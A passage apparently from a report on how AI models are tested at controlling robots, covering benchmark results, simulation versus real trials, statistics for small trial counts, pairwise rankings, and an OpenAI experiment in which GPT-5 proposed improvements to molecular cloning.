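Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score, 48.4 percent, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. The scores include partial progress, so the models finished fewer tasks than the figures might suggest. Models also kept credit for a step even if they later undid it. GPT-6 Astra marked all the trials from video, including its own. AI judges have previously overrated AI work on freelance projects, so it would be worth having people re-mark a sample of the trials.

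Stacking bowls best separated the stronger models from the weaker ones. The gripper couldn't open wide enough to hold a bowl, so it had to pinch the rim, and its sensor gave much the same reading whether or not it had a grip. The five stronger models checked by trying to lift the bowl, and each completed the task in at least 70 percent of trials. The weaker models often let go of bowls they were already holding, and none completed the task in more than 25 percent of trials.

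None of the models completed the task of standing bottles upright. They stood up one bottle in 6 of 180 trials and never stood up two. Leet and colleagues attribute this to their own setup, in which the bottles were almost out of the arms' reach. In Chen and colleagues' trials, which used a different robot, a VLA called π0.5 completed a task of the same name in 5 of 10 attempts.

Leet and colleagues estimate that the best score on these tasks doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. That rate can't continue for long, because a score capped at 100 percent has room for only one more doubling. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) describes much harder simulated jobs. Three leading models failed every main test task, though at least one completed 44 percent of 25 easier ones. When controlling humanoid robots, the models succeeded only at football, where Claude Opus 5.5 kicked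 the ball while falling over. Robots are still far from passing Harnad's Total Turing Test, which requires them to do everything people can do in the physical world.

The table gives the best results from the main tests, with the number of trials for each system.

| Test | Setting | Trials | People | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butter-Bench, October 2025 | Real | 30 | 95% | 40% |
| RoboDojo, July 2026 | Real | 180 | 100% | 12.8% |
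| RoboDojo with GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Simulated | 2,100 | 76% | 22.5% |
| Leet and colleagues, October 2026 | Real | 120 | Not tested | 48.4% (partial credit) |
| BEHAVIOR public set, November 2026 | Simulated | 1,000 | Not tested | 45.4% |

### Whether simulation predicts real trials

Simulation is much cheaper and safer than using real robots, so developers would like to use it as a substitute. Chen and colleagues tested ten vision-language-action models and similar systems in both settings. The rank correlation between the two settings, calculated from the systems' average scores, is about .58. InternVLA-A1, for example, ranked eighth in simulation and second on real robots, while StarVLA-α fell from fourth to eighth.

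The correlation between simulated and real results is only a rough guide. Ten systems are too few to estimate it well, Chen and colleagues deliberately didn't match the real tasks to the simulated ones, and the systems trained on different demonstrations for each setting. A low correlation could therefore come from the tasks or the training as easily as from faults in the simulator.

Tasks can also be harder in a simulator than in the real world. Human operators completed every real task but only 76 percent of the simulated ones. They used virtual-reality equipment in the simulator and a matching pair of arms in the real trials, and the arms may have given them better control.

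Leet and colleagues found that sagging arms and the cameras' differing viewpoints caused problems for every model, though the stronger ones learned to compensate. Simulators often leave out such flaws, and they can also hide the effects of slow decisions. Gemini 4 Argon took so long to decide that an arm sometimes overheated while holding a position, which ended the trial. Berman and colleagues paused their simulator between decisions because controlling a legged robot's joints in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, and the models made fewer than one.

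### Whether written scores predict success with robots

Newer language models usually do better than older ones both on written tests and at controlling robots, so a comparison across models would probably find a positive correlation between the two. But this would be weak evidence that the written tests measure any physical skill, because developers improve many abilities from one model to the next, as in the example of the mechanics' course. A better comparison would use models with similar written scores but different training.

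When Berman and colleagues replaced the robot's camera images with written descriptions, older Claude models did better and newer ones did slightly worse, which suggests that poor vision had limited the older models. Extra reasoning raises scores on many hard written questions, but it made little difference to most of their robot results.

That may already be changing. In Leet and colleagues' trials three months later, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48.3 percent at its extra-high reasoning setting and 38.2 percent at the high one. Once a model can see and grasp well enough, better planning may start to raise its score, and written tests could then predict robot scores better, at least among the best models.

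### Fourteen successes in twenty trials

Suppose a robot stacks bowls successfully in 14 of 20 trials, or 70 percent. Its long-run success rate could be quite different. For a small number of trials, a better formula than the simple one for large benchmarks is the Wilson interval,

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = .70 and n = 20, this gives .668 ± .187, or about 48 to 85 percent. A second robot with 10 successes in 20 would have an interval of about 30 to 70 percent, so the first might not be better at all. With only five trials, as in Butter-Bench, even a perfect record is compatible with a true success rate of 57 percent.

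Measuring a success rate of 70 percent to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 trials. If each trial took ten minutes, including putting the bowls back, testing one task would occupy a robot for more than 50 hours.

The interval also accounts only for chance variation between trials under the same conditions, not for changes such as a different table or a darker room. When Chen and colleagues varied the lighting, background and clutter in their simulator, their best system's score fell from 22 to 1.6.

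Text benchmarks have few of these problems, and the robot tests most like them in this respect are those run in simulation. Larchenko and colleagues paid about $300 to run their VLA through 1,000 attempts at household tasks, which took eight machines about 20 hours. The same test would cost tens of thousands of dollars with Astra in control, at tens of dollars per attempt. When Leet and colleagues tested models on real robot arms, model fees per completed step ranged from $0.38 for the cheapest model to $4.51 for the most expensive. Those fees don't include the cost of the robot or anyone's time.

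Physical trials are also hard to repeat exactly, so in Chen and colleagues' tests, operators lay a transparent picture of the correct arrangement over the live camera view and move the objects until the two match. Three people score each trial without knowing which system they are watching.

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, avoided the need for identical scenes. Evaluators at seven institutions chose their own tasks, ran two unidentified systems one after the other in the same scene, and said which did better. The simplest way to turn such verdicts into a ranking is to give each system an ability θ and assume that

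P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B))).

The formula predicts that a system scoring one unit above another will win about 73 percent of the time. Atreya and colleagues extended it to account for differences in task difficulty. They used 612 comparisons to rank seven systems, and their ranking was closer to the one from exhaustive trials of every system on every task than a ranking from the usual fixed set of tasks was. But a ranking doesn't show whether the top system performs well, because it could fail often and still rank first if the others fail more.

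### Experiments that a model designs and others carry out

A model can produce a physical result by writing alone if skilled people do the physical work. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an attempt to improve molecular cloning, a routine method in which scientists join pieces of DNA and put them into bacteria, which copy the DNA. OpenAI and a biosecurity company, Red Queen Bio, chose a harmless gene for a glowing protein. They asked GPT-5 to find ways to get more correct copies from the same amount of DNA.

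GPT-5 proposed eight to ten changes to the joining step in each round. Scientists carried them out, counted the resulting colonies of bacteria and gave the best results back to the model for the next round. They tried 44 versions over five rounds. They also tried 13 of the model's suggestions for getting the DNA into the bacteria, all in a single round. The staff answered clarifying questions but otherwise gave the model no guidance.

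The best joining method was 2.6 times as efficient as the standard one, and the best way of getting DNA into the bacteria was 36 times as efficient. Together they produced 79 times as many correct copies, which the scientists confirmed by sequencing. The joining method used two proteins that, as far as OpenAI knows, nobody had combined in a laboratory method before. But most of the gain came from a much simpler step, concentrating the bacteria before adding the DNA. Biologists usually avoid handling these cells so roughly because they consider them fragile.

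GPT-5 made the proposals and interpreted the results. The scientists had the experience to carry out a written protocol properly, which the novices in the eight-week laboratory trial lacked. The scientists also made the measurements more reliable by repeating some of them. At first they had tested each version only once, so some of the apparent winners were probably lucky. When they retested the best eight joining methods, many of the improvements shrank, although an expert reading GPT-5's proposals might have found all eight convincing.

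OpenAI reports no comparison with biologists who had the same number of rounds, so the experiment can't show that GPT-5 did better than a specialist would have. The size of the gain also depends on the materials used, and OpenAI doesn't expect the new joining method to replace the standard one for most purposes. But OpenAI did measure a large improvement directly in the laboratory, rather than inferring it from a written score.

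The partners also had a robot carry out some of the work. A language model translated the written protocol into robot actions, a vision system located the tubes and plates, and another program planned the movements. The robot compared the standard method with an improved one from the first round. In its tests the new method was 2.13 times as efficient, close to the 2.39 times measured when people did the work. The robot got only about a tenth as many colonies as people did with either method. But its clumsiness reduced both results by a similar proportion, so the test could still show which method was better.
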